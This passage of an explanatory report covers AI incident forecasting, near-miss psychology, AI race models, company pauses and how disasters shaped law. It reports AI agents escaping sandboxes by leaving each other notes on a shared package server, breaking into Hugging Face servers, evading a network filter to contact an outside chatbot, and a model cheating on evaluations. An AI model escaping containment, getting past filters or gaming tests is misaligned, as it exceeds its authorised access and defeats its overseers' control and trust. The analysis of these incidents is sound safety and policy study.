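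The forecasts were much worse on timing. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. In November 2025 the median forecast was 20 November 2028, with only a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 8 April 2027. It happened in July 2026 at the latest. An earlier copy of the page, from July 2025, had a median of 10 July 2028, so the forecast had become less accurate.

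This doesn't prove that the forecasters were poorly calibrated. Even when forecasts are good, a quarter of events should arrive in the earliest quarter of the forecast range, and only 16 people had taken part. But their forecasts were not very consistent with others on the same site. In December 2024, with about three weeks left in the year, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance of a report before 2025. The question resolved to no. A 5% chance every three weeks would amount to almost 60% a year, whereas the timing forecast of November 2025 implies about 20% a year. Forecasters may have entered 5% because it feels like a small number.

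The record should also include predicted events that did not happen, because anyone who remembers only the break-in will overrate the people who predicted trouble. In May and June 2023, soon after the release of Auto-GPT, an early program for running language models as agents, 43 forecasters predicted when such a system would first be reported to have done significant real-world harm. Their median in Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) was May 2024, and they gave a 75% chance of such a report by mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved in November 2025. Either the forecasters expected harm too early or people could not agree on what counted as "significant".

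Forecasters rightly thought some of the feared events were unlikely. The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* asked whether a fake video or recording would draw US troops into a military incident by October 2025, and that did not happen either.

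In May, two months before the July break-in, traders in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance to one causing more than $100 million in damage during 2026. The known costs of the break-in are far below that threshold, but the question remains open until the end of the year.

The forecasters knew roughly what was coming, but they predicted serious harm from the agents of 2023 too early and breakouts by the agents of 2026 too late. No simple correction, such as moving every date forward by a year, would have fixed both errors.

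### When almost any event could count

Small changes in wording can change a forecast a lot. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave a 75% chance of a malfunction that killed at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. Much of the gap probably comes from the survey's damage threshold, which is a hundred times higher than Metaculus'.

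Whether a forecasting question counts tests matters especially for incidents like those of 2026. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* stood at 61% for a deadline of 2045, far below the 95% that Metaculus users gave for unauthorised access before 2033. The Manifold market covers only high-risk systems, and it excludes tests on fake or simulated systems unless an official body later treats them as a genuine breach. The July agents began in a test but ended up on real servers, and the rules leave borderline cases to the market's creator and moderators.

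IST had similar trouble with its own warning scale. Level 4 lists widespread incidents in real use, three or more worrying behaviours in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. IST found three such behaviours in the British test where an agent invented identities to push malicious code, yet it placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. The Level 2 rating is correct if Level 4 requires everything on the list, but not if one item is enough, and the published summary of the scale does not make clear which rule applies.

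Questions about whether people will treat an event as a warning are the hardest to write. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* was a market on whether a single event would make several major AI organisations sharply shift their efforts towards alignment. Traders gave it 18% in December 2025. One part of the rules requires more than two organisations to change course, while another mentions at least two from a list. The list includes both Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, but not Anthropic. One commenter had already suggested that OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might qualify, and another disagreed. Under these rules, two people could see the same events and honestly resolve the question in opposite ways.

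### Accidents that nobody can list in advance

Forecasting may also have limits that better wording cannot remove. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. The individual faults can be ordinary. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

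Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve this, because each one adds new ways for parts to interact. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and triggered a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and nuclear-armed fighters were preparing to take off when an officer stopped them.

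OpenAI's test systems fit Perrow's description fairly well, because the shared package server connected agents that were supposed to be isolated. An analyst in 2025 could have predicted that agents would escape from a sandbox somewhere, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would do it by leaving each other notes on a package server.

From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Staff in these "high-reliability organisations" looked constantly for small signs of trouble, and junior people could halt an operation. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the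 next day they commended the sailor.

If these researchers are right, an organisation can prevent accidents without predicting the combination of faults that would cause them. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons, including the incident with the bear. He had expected the record to support the more optimistic theory but found that Perrow's theory explained it better. Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that none of those near misses ended in an accidental nuclear detonation.

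The two theories are easier to reconcile for forecasting than for policy. Perrow gives good reasons to doubt forecasts of the exact sequence of an accident, and the Berkeley research gives good reasons to think the accident rate depends on how an organisation behaves. OpenAI was not behaving like the carrier's crew in June 2026, when its on-call staff learned of the message board and let the evaluation continue. An outsider who had known that could sensibly have raised their estimate of the chance of a serious incident without knowing what form it would take.

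Engineers can also specify what must never happen without listing every way it could happen. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety method that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within set limits. One such limit for a test agent would be that it never sends traffic outside the test network. Staff can monitor that limit even if they haven't thought of the package server.

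### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a forecaster tells a company that its agents have an 80% chance of escaping next quarter. The company believes the forecast and closes the route to the internet, and no agent escapes. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though the forecast may have prevented an escape.

A fairer forecast would give a probability of 80% if the route stays open and 5% if the company closes it. Only the number that matches the company's decision can be scored, so the forecaster doesn't get a worse score because the company heeded the warning. But if the company closes the route, the 80% is never tested, and a forecaster who habitually exaggerates could go undetected. The best available check is to look at similar companies that did not act, if there are any.

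A reassuring forecast can also be self-defeating. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to bring in protective rules first. They may be right, but if officials conclude from the low estimate that the rules are unnecessary, the reason for the low estimate disappears. Anyone who publishes such a forecast should say how much it depends on rules that have not been adopted yet.

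Forecasts can even increase the number of recorded incidents by leading companies to search their logs. In that case, a rising count is partly a sign that the forecast was useful.

### What can usefully be forecast today

Forecasts of the kinds of events that will happen are already good enough to act on. Forecasters put the chance of AI systems breaking into other computers at around 90% or more well before it happened, and METR identified the risk from internal agents a couple of months ahead. A developer did not need to know exactly when an event would happen to check whether its test environments could reach the internet.

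Incident rates are useful for forecasting only within narrow limits. A company could forecast its own incidents for the next quarter if it knew how many runs it planned, kept its definitions fixed and kept searching its logs equally hard. Even then, a record like Anthropic's would give a wide range, and a change of model could make that record obsolete. Outsiders who forecast the number of public incidents across the industry are mostly forecasting how hard companies will look for incidents and how much they will disclose.

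Nobody has shown that they can predict which event will come next or when. Forecasters can still identify conditions that make one more likely, such as the three that IST found, and knowing these is probably as useful as knowing the date. They can predict that a capable agent will eventually get out if it has a route and nobody is monitoring it live, without predicting when.

Forecasters have the least evidence about whether people will treat an event as a warning, though more precisely worded questions would help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic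 had already released the models. The ruling may seem pedantic, but the question's wording makes clear what would have counted.

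## How near misses change what AI companies do

People who escape a disaster by luck often feel safer afterward. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, have tested this in experiments, some with NASA staff. Their results are relevant to AI companies because the managers who approve a risky test often also decide what to do after it goes wrong.

### How people read a near miss

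Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both quite differently from the one whose mission failed.

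In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants drive a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to keep going in bad weather. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, gives the figures. A severe sandstorm was 95% likely and had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, so driving on meant about a 38% chance of losing the rover. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others, who otherwise saw the same information.

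The people who drove on knew the odds but felt less at risk. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. *Close encounters*, Dillon's later summary of this research, suggests that near misses change how bad people imagine the consequences will be more than how likely they think the event is. If so, an engineer could give the same failure probability before and after a near miss and still be more willing to approve the next test.

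Even experts seem to take fewer precautions after a near miss. In a 2011 study that Newswise describes, both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less flood insurance, or none, if they had escaped a flood by chance. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

The wording of a near miss can weaken the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and did more to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The study used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

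Peter Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, however, reads this research as showing that people who hear the alarming version of a near miss are about as careful as people who never heard of it. The alarming version therefore mostly undoes the false reassurance. A company that publishes a frank account of its narrow escape may only make its staff as careful as they were before it happened.

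Most of these results come from people choosing between options in made-up scenarios, and evidence from real life is more mixed. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose study Dillon cites, found that this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year. Research on farmers is also divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews earlier studies, some of which found that farmers were more cautious after a close call, while others found that they felt more in control and took more risks.

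### When reassurance is reasonable

Finding a near miss reassuring can be rational. Sandman points out that safety professionals usually think they know how often a near miss turns into an accident, while most other people are still trying to work it out.

Suppose a factory's managers know that one in 50 of its gas leaks ends in an explosion. More leaks then mean more risk, with about an 18% chance of at least one explosion in a year with ten leaks and about 33% in a year with 20. Now suppose the managers of a new factory don't know the ratio and start by treating every possible value as equally likely. After ten leaks without an explosion, their best estimate of the chance that the next leak causes one is one in 12. After 100, it is one in 102. Each harmless leak lowers their estimate of the danger from the next one, although it would have been better not to have any leaks.

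AI developers are more like the new factory, since nobody knows what fraction of agent escapes would lead to a serious accident. A manager therefore has some reason to grow calmer after ten harmless escapes. But it would be a mistake to apply that lower estimate of the risk to the next model, which may be much better at using whatever it gains access to.

### Columbia

The best-known case of false reassurance comes from NASA's space shuttle program. Foam insulation had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights. Investigators later found evidence of this on 65 of the 79 missions for which they had images. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck part of a booster rocket, and NASA launched another shuttle the following month.

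On 16 January 2003, foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. The foam had made a hole, and on 1 February hot gas entered through it during the return to Earth and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more when its leaders acted on what they said about safety and stressed the importance of its projects. The shuttle Columbia flew when staff were reporting few near misses.

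We should be careful with this example, because people remember the foam only because it led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Sandman calls this hindsight bias. After an accident, investigators almost always find earlier warnings, but nobody lists the similar warnings that led to nothing. A fair test would compare the foam with all the other faults that recurred on the shuttle.

OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking evaluation continue in June 2026 despite the warning signs, much as NASA had done with the foam. Both of the readings in the experiments fit the July breach that followed. Hugging Face locked the intruders out, which makes its defences look resilient. But many of the agents had already stopped for unknown reasons, which looks more like luck.

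### What an incident changes for a developer

Even managers who interpret an incident correctly will consider what their company would lose by slowing down. An incident can raise a developer's own estimate of the danger. It can also lead the developer to expect more legal and reputational harm, including the risk that a candid report will help people who sue it. Customers may hesitate to give its agents access to their systems. The developer may also fear that governments will write stricter rules if it does nothing.

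Employees can add to the pressure, as they did in 2026 with the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*. AI companies have some reason to listen because they compete for a small number of researchers. Resigning can be a stronger signal than signing a letter because the employee gives up more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned that AI could kill all humans, left Anthropic in September before his shares had vested, NDTV reported.

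Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month's pause would halve the chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion. If managers put that chance at 1%, the pause saves an expected $100 million. If an incident persuades them that it is 5%, the pause saves an expected $500 million. They should pause if the pause costs less than it saves, so the incident would change their decision if lost sales and idle equipment cost between $100 million and $500 million.

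An incident can also give companies a reason to be less cautious. Klonick complained that a containment failure like the July breach can also advertise a powerful product. A company also loses more by delaying if a rival uses the time to take its customers or build something the company can't catch up with.

The calculation includes only the company's own losses. In a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the company would suffer its share even if a rival were responsible.

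### A race that danger does not slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI. In the model, making the possible disaster worse does not slow them at all. Tan, a finance researcher, mainly has the US and China in mind, but the reasoning could apply to two companies.

The model uses five quantities:

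- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the loss that each player suffers if it is not.
- S is the share of V that goes to the player who comes second.

The player who deploys first (the leader) and the one who does not (the follower) can expect these payoffs:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D. When a player compares leading with following, this loss cancels out:

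Leader minus follower: (1 − 2S)πV − I

A player therefore prefers to lead when V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player in this region expects a loss from deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects a larger loss from coming second.

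For example, suppose V is 100, I is 10 and D is 500, in any unit of money. Suppose also that the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and that the leader takes everything, so S is 0. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and the follower expects −100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but leading is 70 better than following. With the other values fixed, the suicide region covers every value of V from 12.5 to 137.5.

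Now suppose a warning shot convinces both players that a disaster would be twice as bad, so D rises to 1,000. The leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Leading still beats following by 70. The only change is that the suicide region grows, with its upper limit rising to 262.5. Tan concludes that warning shots will not slow the race by themselves, although they could do so if they led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the leader pay for unsafe deployment or share the prize. (Two of the formal propositions contain algebraic slips, one of them a subtraction in the wrong order, but the cancellation of D is correct.)

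The players lose a lot by hurrying. In the model, safety (π) improves with research time (τ) according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 per year, the players reach 80% safety after about 3.2 years. One more year would raise safety to about 88% and the leader's expected payoff from −30 to about +17. But neither player can safely take that year if it believes the other will deploy in the meantime.

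A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and sees signs of it in how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have justified competing. The table extends the example, still with V at 100, I at 10 and S at 0.

| Chance that own AGI is safe | Chance that rival's is safe | Loss in a disaster (D) | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
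|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 80% | 80% | 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 80% | 70% | 500 | −30 | −150 | 120 |
| 80% | 70% | 1,000 | −130 | −300 | 170 |
| 60% | 60% | 500 | −150 | −200 | 50 |
| 60% | 80% | 500 | −150 | −100 | −50 |

A near miss inside a company is mainly evidence about how likely that company is to cause a disaster. Tan's discussion of warning shots leaves this out and treats a warning as evidence about how bad a disaster would be. The last two rows show how a near miss could affect the race. If both players lower their estimate of everyone's safety, the race slows slightly at most. If a company decides that it is less safe than its rival, it should prefer to let the rival go first, though it may not admit to itself that it is less safe.

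### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends most on what a player expects its rival to do. In the model, a player who holds back gains no safety, because the rival deploys anyway and exposes both to the risk of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival will also hold back with probability q, in which case nobody deploys and both get zero. The size of the disaster, D, then matters again. In the first row of the table, holding back is the better choice if q is above 70%, but if D doubles, q only has to be above 35%.

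In the suicide region, by definition, a player expects to lose by deploying, so two players who trusted each other to wait would both wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found something similar in a 2025 model for RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side should assume the other is accelerating. That may be true of the US and China, but it is an assumption about their beliefs, and a warning shot that both sides saw could change them.

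The winner must also take nearly everything. In the example, if the follower kept more than about 44% of the value, neither player would want to go first. Tan assumes the follower's share is close to zero because the first AGI would give its owner lasting military and economic dominance. No company has gained that kind of dominance from the models sold so far, since several have large revenues and they regularly overtake each other.

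Finally, the disaster must hurt both players equally. If the leader alone would lose a further 350 in a disaster, through lawsuits or the loss of its business, the advantage of leading in the first row would disappear. Near misses like those of 2026 mostly hurt the company involved. OpenAI, but not its competitors, had to explain the Hugging Face breach to the public. The model is therefore not evidence that companies will ignore incidents that embarrass only them.

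As evidence for the model, Tan observes that the US and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. But they would also have accelerated if their leaders did not believe the warnings.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the incidents of summer 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks, covering training meant to prepare models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning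 run stayed on hold until 28 August.

After finding break-ins by its own models, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal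 tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
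| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No end date when announced in September | OpenAI said it would resume once confident of added safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, as reported on 28 September | GPT-6 Astra remained its flagship |

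The September pause is the better evidence that OpenAI had learned something. Before the July breach, the company took about 40 days to open a security incident over unauthorised internet access. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, it stopped a much larger amount of work within days because a single agent had sent messages to a chatbot. But the same event counts against the August measures, since the agent got out only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

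### What the pauses cost

The August pauses probably cost the companies little relative to their size. They lasted weeks and covered particular kinds of training, and a company can often use the idle chips for something else. Neither company stopped selling its existing models, and Anthropic released a new one the day after it disclosed its pause.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably put OpenAI at a greater disadvantage because its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially for a restricted group only. There is no sign that either company held back because OpenAI had, and anyone who fears an AI race would have expected them not to.

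OpenAI's finances show no obvious damage. In mid-August, The Business Times put its revenue at more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported the same day that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. These figures suggest that investors and customers did not punish the company heavily for the breach or the pauses, but GPT-6 Astra went on sale between the two revenue reports, so the effects of those events cannot be separated from the effect of the launch.

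This could encourage other companies to pause, since pausing evidently does not have to ruin them, but it could equally lead them to conclude that they can survive a serious breach.

### Whether they would have paused anyway

Some of these measures had other causes. The safety framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 already required safeguards during the development of any model with critical abilities, so the company would have had to restrict work on Astra even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face. Any company that finds intruders in its research systems also has to stop and repair those systems, whatever it thinks about the long-term danger of AI.

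Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations is easier to attribute to the incidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, and without that search Anthropic would have had little reason to stop the tests.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. A company might refuse to release a model that exceeds its authority even in a year without incidents. However, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to the public despite that model's record of cheating on METR's tests. OpenAI may have raised its standards after July, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse. An outsider would need results for both models on the same tests to tell which explanation is right.

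Changes are most likely to last when they do not keep a product off the market. Once a company has built live monitoring like the system OpenAI had added by October, running it costs much less than a pause.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In February it had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

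According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Both firm pledges therefore concern the one step a company can take without falling behind. Companies endorsed a slower pace in general, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down first. This fits Tan's account of how competitors behave, but it would also fit companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown and thought acting alone would be useless. BetaKit reported that in November Christiano still thought AI development was unlikely to slow soon.

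Evaluators inside rival companies could still make a later agreement easier. If they could credibly report that a competitor was far from deploying a dangerous system, a company would have more time to work on safety. Tan makes this argument for verification in general but warns that verification could backfire near the end of a race. A company that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush to release its own unsafe system first. Evaluators who report only on safety and keep a company's progress confidential would be less likely to set off such a rush, but would also give rivals less reason to wait.

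## When accidents and near misses have changed law

A company that pauses on its own leaves its rivals free to carry on, whereas a law can stop them all. Legislators sometimes pass such laws within months of an accident that killed nobody, but governments sometimes change very little after millions of people die. Political scientists have studied these different responses since the 1980s, mostly using disasters unrelated to AI.

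### Policy windows

The US political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account in 1984. He described three "streams" that run through a political system more or less independently (Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a short period in which the three come together.

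Somebody still has to use the policy window. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they usually have a solution ready long before anyone wants it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that they need one because attention often jumps to another problem before officials have had time to consider their options from scratch, so many windows close unused.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a window of this kind without a disaster. The chatbot reached an estimated 100 million users in two months and drew politicians' attention. EU legislators already had a draft of the AI Act, and they added rules for general-purpose models to it. Several governments set up AI safety institutes. But there was no draft treaty that the major powers were close to accepting, and the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

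An incident can also get attention without producing a law. Signé describes a later model by Herweg and colleagues that has two windows. In the first, a problem becomes attached to a proposal. In the second, the proposal has to survive vetoes, bargaining and the balance of seats between parties. An AI incident could open the first window and lead to months of hearings, but no law.

Politicians may also respond to some kinds of public concern more than others. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects influenced the agenda of the US Congress, but discussion of its ethics did not. If the same is true of incidents, an AI failure that costs people money may influence Congress more than a more alarming one that costs less.

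### Why earthquakes lead to more laws than hurricanes

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a set of lecture slides by Thomas Birkland (2005), gives a stricter definition. The event must be harmful or potentially harmful, affect a particular community, and become known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. A near miss can therefore qualify, but only if people hear about it. If a company discloses an AI agent's escape months later, the escape will probably have much less effect on the political agenda.

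Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. But they do not automatically open policy windows. According to Signé's summary, whether a window opens depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act.

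Birkland's best comparison is between earthquakes and hurricanes. In 1933 an earthquake in Long Beach, California, wrecked several schools, and the state passed a law that year requiring safer school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California passed laws on hospitals and on building near faults. In 1986 it passed two more laws that Birkland traces to the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, which had done no harm in California.

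Birkland found only one hurricane that had as much influence on state law, Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but did not create one for wind damage until 2004.

He gives several reasons. Seismologists and structural engineers formed a large professional community that pressed for a national programme, whereas hurricanes had only a small equivalent community. People dread earthquakes more because they come without warning, while forecasts let people prepare for a hurricane or leave. Engineers can make buildings resist earthquakes, but reducing hurricane damage often means telling people where they can't build, which is unpopular.

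Testimony to Congress shows the difference between the two communities. Witnesses on hurricanes mostly talked about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. Witnesses on earthquakes also talked about relief after a specific earthquake, but otherwise they discussed the national programme for reducing the hazard. Experts were therefore making the case for prevention in the years between earthquakes. We should be a little careful with this explanation, because large earthquakes have also repeatedly struck California, a rich state, and Birkland's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the experts' work from the effect of that bad luck.

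Industrial accidents give people more room to argue about the cause. Birkland's *After Disaster* shows that public outrage over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. But even that spill had competing explanations, including an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and interest groups try to spread the explanation that suits them. Similarly, people who blame the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI misconfiguring a server will want a different law from people who blame it on misaligned agents.

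### Thalidomide

From the late 1950s, doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide. It caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies. An American company applied to sell it in the US in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors in Europe had discovered the danger.

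The company had already given thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the US. The drug was an accident for those families and a near miss for the country as a whole, where it could have deformed thousands of babies.

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, mainly because he objected to high prices and ineffective drugs. By June 1962 his opponents had removed much of its content. Then on 15 July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress restored and strengthened parts of the bill and passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story appeared.

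The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also made them wait for the FDA's approval. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time. This was a heeded warning, because it made a similar disaster less likely. But the law fit the problem only loosely, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative and a rule about effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The law also left out Kefauver's measures to lower prices, which had been his main purpose.

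### Three nuclear accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, released very little radiation, and nobody died. But officials contradicted each other, and around 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out 12 days earlier and added to the alarm.

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules on operator training, control room design and emergency planning. Some of this work had started before the accident. A federal task force had recommended in December 1978 that plants prepare emergency plans for the surrounding ten miles, and the NRC made this a requirement in 1980. In December 1979 the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,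 whose members inspect and rate each other's plants.

Other governments asked for the American reports, and some sent observers, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and the accident mostly revealed faults that the US could correct by itself. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety reviews to countries that requested them.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, IAEA members adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping countries respond to one.

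They could move quickly because the Soviet Union and Western countries already belonged to the IAEA, which had staff who could draft treaties and had published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions reduced the harm an accident would cause abroad, but they did not make reactors safer. Countries did not adopt a convention on reactor safety itself until 1994.

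The Fukushima accident of March 2011 has the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, yet the IAEA's members responded with a voluntary action plan. Most of the radioactive material drifted out over the Pacific. International law also had a less obvious gap, because the two conventions adopted after Chernobyl were already in place. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 convention on reactor safety. The US was among the members that opposed it, and in February 2015 the convention's members chose a non-binding declaration instead.

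Fukushima changed national policy more than it changed treaties. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and Germany decided within months of the accident to close all its reactors.

### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for about ten years. In March 1985 countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

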